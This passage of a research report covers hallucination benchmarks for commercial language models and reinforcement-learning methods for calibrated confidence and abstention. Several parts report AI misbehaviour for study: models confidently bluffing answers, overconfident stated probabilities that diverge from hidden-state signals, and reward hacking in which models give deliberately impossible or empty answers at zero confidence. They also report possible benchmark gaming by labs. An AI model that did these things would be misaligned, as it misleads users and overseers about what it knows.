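Greater knowledge can hardly explain the whole change, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 71% of the questions it answered. If it had declined questions at random, it would have known the answers to about 70% of the full set, but the highest accuracy any model had reached on these questions by September 2026 was 67%. So it must have been quite selective about which questions it declined, even if the 4% figure is too flattering.

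Other differences could have affected the comparison. The published totals don't separate partly correct answers from abstentions, so some of the 1,106 may be vaguer answers rather than abstentions. Artificial Analysis had also released 600 of the questions for developers to use, and a laboratory could train a model on those or similar ones.

### A fall that did not last at OpenAI

OpenAI's results were less steady. GPT-5.1 made about 1,000 fewer errors than GPT-5 and gave 184 fewer right answers. The hallucination rate then went back up to 80% with GPT-5.2 and reached 86% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had by then published its argument that models should stop guessing, but knowing about the incentive to guess and having reduced guessing once were not enough to keep it down.

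Part of this swing came from the amount of reasoning. At a medium setting, GPT-5.2 had a rate of only 61%. At the "xhigh" setting, it answered 789 more questions, of which 46% were right, so the additional answers slightly lowered its net score. Reasoning had the opposite effect in Claude Opus 4.5, which gave 299 more right answers and 734 fewer wrong ones with reasoning turned on. Its rate fell from 75% to 60%. Each comparison is between two settings of the same model, so a difference in stored facts can't explain either result. More reasoning can help a model notice that it doesn't know, or it can lead the model to justify a guess. The effect presumably depends on how the company trained the model.

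By September 2026, models with similar net scores differed widely in how often they gave wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model had an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 15% and a net score of 42. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a net score of 43, with an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 24 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon about 8. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while someone who can't would probably prefer Gemini 4 Argon.

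Gemini 4 Argon lost more right answers through caution than Gemini 3.1 Pro had. It gave about 14 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also 5 fewer right ones. If both models knew the same facts, about a quarter of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. This would be expected if models first eliminated the errors that are easiest to detect, leaving errors that are harder for them to tell from knowledge. The difference could also arise just because the two models store different facts.

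### The newest figures

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and fixed those that were ambiguous or contained errors. It also uses a different model as the grader than the original paper did.

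Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate dropped from 15% to 4% between them, although Google had not released a new model under that name. Faulty questions may account for some of the drop. If the answer key is wrong, a right answer counts as an error, which inflates the rate most for a model that makes few real errors. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%.

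The next table gives results on version 1.1 per 100 questions. They are calculated from the rounded figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so the counts may be off by about one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
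| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Press reports have confused the two Gemini 4 models. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gave the 4% rate to Carbon and described it as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) also named Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. The 4% rate is Argon's, and Carbon's is 11%. Wrong answers make up about 2% of all Argon's responses and, by coincidence, between 4% and 5% of Carbon's, so Voss's figure is roughly right as a share of all Carbon's responses but wrong as its hallucination rate.

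Carbon is more useful than Argon for most purposes. It gave ten more right answers per 100 questions and two or three more wrong ones. But its lead depends on the size of the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 would come first of the four if there were no penalty for wrong answers, and Argon would come first if the penalty were nine points each.

Anthropic's position has reversed since the benchmark began. In November 2025 its models had the three lowest hallucination rates, the lowest being 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 know far more, but they decline a much smaller share of the questions they can't answer than Google's models do. They don't necessarily give more wrong answers than their predecessors, since Claude 4.1 Opus was wrong on about 31 of every 100 questions in the first version of the benchmark.

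### What companies gain and lose by declining

Hallucination now affects a model's place in the best-known ranking that Artificial Analysis publishes, its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into a score out of 100. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination:

points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

This formula sets a different price on guessing from the net score's. Writing *A* for accuracy and *H* for the hallucination rate, both as fractions, one more answer raises the index only if its chance of being right is above

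1 ÷ (3 − 2*A* − *H*)

That is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 83% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's figure is higher partly because it left fewer questions without a right answer, so each new error raises its rate more.

The 5 points were enough to affect which model came first. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Carbon overtook it a day later with 59. Carbon's lower hallucination rate gave it an advantage of nearly 2 points, so without that part of the formula Claude Opus 5.5 would probably still have been first. A company that wants to advertise the top model therefore has a direct reason to train for abstention, which accuracy-only grading would not provide.

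Press coverage adds to the pressure. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* told readers that another Google model would almost always try to bluff when it lacked an answer, though it acknowledged that the model did very well on other tests. Business customers can suffer more tangible harm. Voss cites a public tracker that had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Voss also cites a sanction of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had filed such citations. Jackson and colleagues chose their six fields, which account for 44% of US wages, with business customers in mind.

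Laboratories also use factuality to promote their models, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini and Meta's stated aim for Llama 3. Such claims are evidence that companies see a market for models that make fewer errors, but they are weaker evidence about the models themselves, because each company chooses the test, the earlier model for comparison and the measure to report. OpenAI's next releases also show that a claim about one model may not hold for its successors.

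Users may leave a chatbot that often declines to answer. A rival that answers everything looks more helpful to people who don't check its answers, and many never do. Human raters reportedly prefer confident answers, which would also push training towards answering. For casual questions, a guess labelled as a guess may well be more useful than a refusal.

It is unclear how much this risk matters. Google released a model that was five points less accurate than its predecessor and declined or only partly answered two fifths of the original questions, so it evidently considered the trade-off worthwhile. But at the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the two leading models with the lowest hallucination rates, were available only to selected users, and Artificial Analysis doesn't measure whether people stop using a model.

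The difficulty of the questions also weakens the objection. Argon declined or partly answered half of the questions in version 1.1, but those ask for facts that only a specialist is likely to know. If its abstentions are selective, it would decline a far smaller share of ordinary questions, most of which it can answer. Users would then see refusals mainly when the model would otherwise have invented an answer. A model that declined at random or because of unusual wording would annoy them much more, so the commercial case for abstention depends on how selective it is.

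### Ordinary questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, shows how chatbots behave on questions the public might ask. For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. They assessed the responses to 22 of the questions by hand, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Their criteria included factual accuracy, consistency over time and whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty.

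The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or an official figure. Several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

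Training a model to decline obscure questions would probably do little about the first two faults. A model that learned a rule when it was correct can show every internal sign of knowing it after the rule has changed, as models can with other falsehoods they have learned firmly. The model would need some indication that the subject changes over time. An answer that is correct for England but not for Scotland needs a qualification, and "I don't know" would be a worse response.

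Inconsistency is more promising, because comparing a chatbot's answers from different days could reveal uncertainty that no single answer shows. A user who asks only once can't make this comparison. The answers might also differ because the model was updated or the search results changed, which would make the differences a poor guide to what the model knows.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate error rates or rank companies, and Full Fact did not design the study to test abstention. Still, its findings show that models can improve greatly on hard questions with one short answer and keep common kinds of overconfidence.

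### What a falling hallucination rate leaves open

Laboratories publish little about how they reduced guessing in their commercial models. Google may have trained its model to refuse questions it had answered wrongly, as in the published recipes, used a reward that penalizes wrong answers, or changed how the model reasons. These methods could have very different effects on subjects outside the training data, even if they produce the same score here.

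Companies may also have optimized for the ranking itself. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that, across the industry, raising benchmark scores is expensive but well understood, while deciding which scores deserve raising is hard. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, which guards against the crudest kind of gaming. The low rates of Google's models also stayed low when the 600 published questions were removed, so they did not depend on memorizing those questions. But a company can write thousands of similar questions and train a model to decline the ones it gets wrong. The model might learn a general skill that way, or it might learn to recognize short, specialized questions that come with an invitation to decline.

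Ordinary users rarely invite a model to decline, and a change of instructions was enough to make GPT-5-mini almost stop declining. AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't show how often Gemini 4 Carbon would admit ignorance to someone who simply asked a question. Running the same questions without the prompt's sentence about wrong answers would be an easy way to find out.

Making each model answer the questions it had declined would also help. Researchers could then count the right answers lost to abstention directly, instead of assuming that two successive models know the same facts. Comparing models question by question could also show whether Gemini 4 Carbon abstains where its own knowledge is lacking or only on questions that are generally difficult, which can't be determined from each model's totals.

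Even that test would rely on an answer key, as every result in the ranking does. Models taking AA-Omniscience are also never asked for a probability, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as a measure of "knowledge calibration". The grader and the user cannot distinguish an answer that the model considers 55% likely from one it considers 99% likely, so a model could earn a high net score without expressing the difference.

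## Rewarding calibrated confidence with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state, along with its answer, the probability that the answer is right. A program grades the answer, and the reward depends on both the grade and the stated probability. Researchers turned to this method after finding that the usual reward, which depends only on whether the answer is right, can make models more overconfident and less willing to abstain.

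### What right-or-wrong rewards do to uncertainty

Much of reasoning models' ability comes from training with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the answer key and 0 for anything else. Developers often use this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one question, and the algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

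Suppose a group of eight responses contains one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". The abstention scores 0, below the average of 1/8, so the algorithm makes it less likely, just as it does the wrong answers. If the group contains no right answer, all eight responses score 0 and nothing changes. The reward can therefore make abstaining less likely but never more likely. When Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with this kind of two-valued reward in *TruthRL*, the model's abstentions quickly fell to almost none.

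Stated confidence can become less reliable too, because the reward does not depend on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They then asked the model how confident it was. Its accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, but it gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% or more. On six other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed, while its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. When it stated a confidence of 80% to 90% on those datasets, it was right only about 30% of the time.

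The damage varies between models. After the same training, Qwen3-8B's ECE on the other datasets rose from 0.28 to 0.29, and its AUROC improved slightly.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention more broadly, testing 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg, when the dog's weight is not given. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* also found that a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy but generally lowered abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap that Li and Gu found between detecting an unsolvable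 problem and declining to answer it.

The 24% figure is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models. Tülu 3, an open series of models, allows a more direct test because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the final stage, reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards, reduced abstention.

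### A reward for the right probability

The method that Damani and colleagues propose, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a probability *q* that the answer is right. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one loses *q*². If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

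*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward, at *p*², by stating its true chance of being right. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The next table shows what different statements earn when *p* is 0.3.

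| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

If the model can find another answer with a 50% chance of being right, it can get an expected reward of 0.25 by giving that answer and stating 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% gets no reward, so it never beats an honest attempt. But the advantage of trying is small on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under right-or-wrong scoring but only 0.02 under RLCR.

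Other penalties also make the true chance the best number to state. One is the logarithmic penalty, which subtracts −log *q* for a right answer and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit. With *q* = *p*, the expected reward becomes

*p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

With natural logarithms, this is −0.31 when *p* is 0.3. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers lowers this threshold but can't bring it to zero.

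Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an impossible answer with 0% confidence. Under the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the impossible answer almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. Under the Brier penalty, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version still reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

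Without the reward for correctness, the model trained on HotpotQA learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gets a perfect Brier score because such answers are wrong.

### How well RLCR works

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They left both relevant paragraphs in a third of the questions, one in another third and none in the rest. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained a separate classifier of the same size to predict which answers were correct from the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

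| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
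| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: same, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. Its effect on the other datasets is more impressive because AUROC also rose, which a uniform cut in confidence could not achieve. The model trained on mathematics improved less on unfamiliar datasets, and on mathematics the classifier was better than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

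An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and it is an average over datasets with very different results. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that the HotpotQA-trained model had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it was right only 12.1% of the time. Averages can also make a model that is always confident look better calibrated than it is. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated because it always stated 85% to 100% confidence.

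Most of the improvement came from the reward, and a smaller part from having the model analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the right-or-wrong model to write such an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

RLCR also improved calibration in OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, and other researchers have reproduced the effect. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and found that RLCR gave a lower ECE than right-or-wrong rewards in all three, on mathematics and elsewhere. But they also found a larger loss of accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.1% on mathematics with RLCR and 59.5% with right-or-wrong rewards. The derivation shows which response earns the most, but training may not find that response. Lee and Lee were promoting a rival method, so they may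 have had less reason to tune RLCR carefully.

### Rewards with three outcomes

A simpler option is to give abstention its own reward, without using probabilities. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. In a GRPO group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, so training makes them more likely. In groups that also contain right answers, abstentions can score below average and become less likely.

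Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions. The next table shows average results without access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Refusal-aware fine-tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward with two values | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL abstained about as often as the fine-tuned model but gave many more right answers. Per hundred questions, it gave about one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong answers than the untrained model.

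TruthRL could have achieved this by choosing better when to abstain or by giving better answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. They left the original model unchanged and added a filter that withheld its least confident answers, with the threshold set so that the filtered model answered as many questions as TruthRL. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. It had been wrong on 59.5% of those withheld by a filter based on token probabilities, and on 84.6% of those withheld by a filter based on agreement among several samples. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more accurately.

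TruthRL's abstentions are therefore about as selective as those based on sample agreement, but TruthRL needs only one response to decide. That is a useful result for training, though it does not beat the best filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did slightly better by training a model only for accuracy and then using a probe to withhold answers. At the same answer rate, this combination's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but most of the internal information survived, since a probe retrained on the new hidden states was still almost as good at spotting errors.

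A reward with three outcomes also teaches a model to abstain at only one confidence threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. The model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's, but it had not been trained to state a probability. Zhai, Liang and Kang argue in *Abstain-R1* that when a question lacks necessary information, a model should also explain what is missing, and they include this explanation in the reward.

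### Training compared with a simple filter

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach Qwen3-14B to follow different confidence thresholds for answering. Each prompt stated a threshold *τ*. A right answer earned 1 − *τ*, a wrong one lost *τ* and an abstention earned 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right was above *τ*. The model was trained on thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested mainly on two it had not seen, 65% and 85%.

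The experiment compared four versions of the training, each with three random seeds and the same 504 TriviaQA questions. The first version compared responses in groups of four, and the second in groups of eight. Both showed each question with only one threshold. The third used groups of eight and showed each question with all three thresholds. The fourth used the same prompts as the third, but its reward always used a threshold of 75%, regardless of the threshold in the prompt.

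The simple filter did not require training the model. The original Qwen3-14B answered each question and then gave its P(True) for the answer. Terven and colleagues calibrated this probability on 500 other TriviaQA questions, and the filter showed the answer only if the calibrated value was above the threshold. They also trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The selector judged the same answers as the filter.

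The scores below are averages over both new thresholds and, for trained methods, over the three seeds. The error rates cover only the questions each method answered.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained, groups of four, one threshold | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
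| Trained, groups of eight, one threshold | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Trained, groups of eight, three thresholds | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Same, with a fixed reward | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Simple filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
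| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced guessing, but no version beat the simple filter on TriviaQA. The best version answered more questions than the filter and had a slightly lower error rate, but it scored lower because it hardly adjusted to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only two percentage points, while the filter's share fell from 40.2% to 0.1%. At the 85% threshold, answers that are right 78% of the time lose points.

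The algorithm may explain part of this failure. If all eight responses in a group are answers, changing the threshold changes every reward by the same amount. Subtracting the group's average reward then cancels the change, so the model can learn about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

The differences between the training versions were inconclusive. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold helped with two seeds and hurt with the third. But the selector beat the filter on TriviaQA with every seed, and the 99% interval for its advantage was 0.010 to 0.026. When Terven and colleagues gave the filter the selector's 8,000 graded answers, its score did not improve, so the selector must have learned something that P(True) lacked.

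On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, no method did better than always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers better than P(True) did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.648), but its probabilities, calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high.

The grading program counted an answer as right only if its text matched a listed answer. In a check of 150 responses, a reviewer accepted 40 answers that the program had marked wrong, but correcting these grades hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. Training used the same strict grading, which would have taught the models to withhold some right answers. Reinforcement learning might therefore do better with more lenient grading and more training questions. In an earlier round, the same model scored 0.17 higher on TriviaQA with a penalty for errors than with right-or-wrong rewards.

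### When the stated confidence does not move

RLCR's reward can also fail to change a model's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues tried several versions of it on Qwen3-14B with TriviaQA questions, sampling 32 responses to each. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The ECE was 0.194 at both the start and the end. They did little tuning on these runs and conclude only that calibration did not emerge easily in their setting.

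*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* offers an explanation. Three current reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning learns only from responses that the model actually produces, so it gets little evidence about numbers that the model rarely states. The strength of the push towards a number is

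π × (expected reward for that number − average expected reward)

where π is the probability that the model states it.

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states either 90% or 30% confidence, stating 30% earns 0.36 more reward on average. When the model states 30% in a fifth of its responses, training pushes it toward 30% with a strength of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.36, or about 0.058. When it states 30% only once in a thousand responses, the push is 160 times weaker, and a group of 32 responses has only about a 3% chance of including one that states 30%.

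In an RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept choosing among a few high confidence values. The finished model still had a higher average AUROC on mathematics tests than the original (0.82 against 0.72). But its confidence adjusted poorly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

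To remedy this, the researchers fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning so that it would use the whole range of confidence values. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's grade. If the model got 10 of the 50 right, the target was 60% for a right answer and 10% for a wrong one. They then chose equal numbers of examples for each target value. After RLCR, the model's ECE on non-mathematical tests was 0.18 with this fine-tuning and 0.31 without it. The fine-tuning also improved average calibration and AUROC with four other reinforcement learning methods.

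RLCR's success may therefore depend on how much a model's stated confidence varies at the start. Damani and colleagues began their main experiments with a model straight from pretraining, while Xi and colleagues began with one its developer had already trained as an assistant.

### What can earn the reward

RLCR's reward depends only on the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was graded correct. A model can therefore earn it by reading its own internal state or by learning which kinds of question are hard.

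Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions about opera and a 10% chance on the other half. If it states 95% confidence every time, its expected reward is 0.05. If it learns only that it gets half of all opera questions right and states 50%, the reward rises to 0.25. If it states 90% on the first half and 10% on the second, the reward is 0.41. The reward is therefore highest when the model tells the two groups apart, but the model can get more than half of the possible improvement by learning only its average accuracy on opera questions.

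The gains on unfamiliar datasets are some evidence that RLCR teaches the model more than cues specific to its training set. For example, detecting that a HotpotQA question lacks a relevant paragraph would not help with trivia questions that come with no paragraphs. But an ability to judge how hard questions are in general could transfer just as well, so the gains don't show whether the model's confidence depends on its own knowledge.

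A better test is whether confidence changes with the answer when the question stays the same. Damani and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each question and found that confidence varied more between solutions than between repeated analyses of one solution. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence picked the right answer more often than a majority vote did. RLCR's confidence scores therefore contain some information about the particular answer, but much of it may also be available from the written solution. Large classifiers predicted correctness about equally well whether they were given RLCR's responses with the scores removed or the right-or-wrong model's responses, which contained no analysis of uncertainty.

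Xi and colleagues measured the distinction directly in Qwen3-14B, which had no calibration training. On TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 over all answers but only 0.64 when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Its confidence mostly distinguished questions it could answer from those it could not. Taking the same measurement before and after RLCR would show which ability the reward improves. To test for private knowledge, researchers would also need a control like Kim and Moon's, in which a second model learns to predict the first model's results.

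Another approach bases the reward on how consistent the model's own answers are. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. The model earned the confidence reward for saying "sure" when at least five samples agreed with its answer and "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward for right answers discouraged it from repeating one wrong answer.

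One study trained Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank facts and scored how well it answered questions it knew and declined the rest. The trained model scored 74.3 on those facts, below the 79.0 for R-Tuning, which uses an answer key to choose which questions to refuse. On TriviaQA, it scored 70.8 against R-Tuning's 49.5. Most of that gain seems to come from reinforcement learning rather than from using agreement, since ordinary fine-tuning on a measure of agreement scored only 47.7 on TriviaQA, while reinforcement learning on the same data scored 65.0.

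## Copying an internal signal into the model's stated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which confidence statements earn a high reward. A more direct approach is to measure an internal signal, write its value into training examples, and fine-tune the model to state it. Xi and colleagues tried this after a reward like RLCR's did not change their model's confidence. Their method, Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation), is the most direct attempt so far to make a model's stated confidence match its hidden states.

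### Reading confidence from hidden states

The method starts with a reasoning model that writes out its working, then an answer, then a confidence from 1 to 100. Xi and colleagues used two, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. On 10,000 TriviaQA questions, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the model has finished its reasoning but has not yet written the answer. They then fitted a linear probe to predict whether the answer would be graded correct:

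*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, a list of 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-14B. The probe multiplies each number by its weight in *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. It worked best on hidden states from about 60% of the way through each network.

They compared the probe with the models' stated confidence on 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets. One of these, EntityQuestions, contains simple factual questions about people, places and things. The accuracy column is for Qwen3-14B.

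| Questions | Accuracy | Qwen ECE, stated | Qwen ECE, probe | Qwen AUROC, stated | Qwen AUROC, probe | Ministral AUROC, stated | Ministral AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.919 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.734 | 0.902 |
| NQ-Open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.643 | 0.816 |
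| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 | 0.531 | 0.628 |

The probe also had a much lower ECE than stated confidence in Ministral-3-8B (0.023 against 0.247 on TriviaQA, and 0.043 against 0.627 on EntityQuestions). Xi and colleagues had fitted the probe only to TriviaQA, but it stayed fairly well calibrated on the harder datasets, where stated confidence was poorly calibrated. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.661, averaging roughly 73% when about 7% of the model's answers were right.

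Other researchers have found the same gap in different tasks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model on questions about future events. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A probe's expected calibration error was about half that of the model's stated probabilities (0.044 against 0.093). In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the model's hidden states clearly indicated that an earlier step of a computation was corrupted, but its stated confidence reflected little more than whether the final output looked plausible.

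Rescaling the stated numbers is not enough. Xi and colleagues fitted a correction to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, which reduced its ECE there to 0.013, but the corrected numbers still had an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three datasets. Rescaling also can't make the numbers better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues argue that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, so the stated confidence needs a different source.

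### Writing the probe's score into training examples

Probe-SD uses the probe only to prepare training data:

1. Sample 20 responses from the model to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions.
2. Score each response with the probe, and overwrite the confidence in the response with that score.
3. Keep one response per question in which the wording fits the new number.
4. Fine-tune the pretrained version of the same model on 10,000 of these responses.

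Qwen3-14B was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow. The model reasoned that it was York, said it wasn't completely sure, and stated a confidence of 85. The probe gave this response 66.5%, so Xi and colleagues changed 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and after the answer. They left the rest of the response unchanged, including the wrong answer.

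The model therefore learns to state a different level of confidence in its own answers. This avoids the danger Schulman saw in ordinary fine-tuning, that a model would be trained to produce facts it doesn't know.

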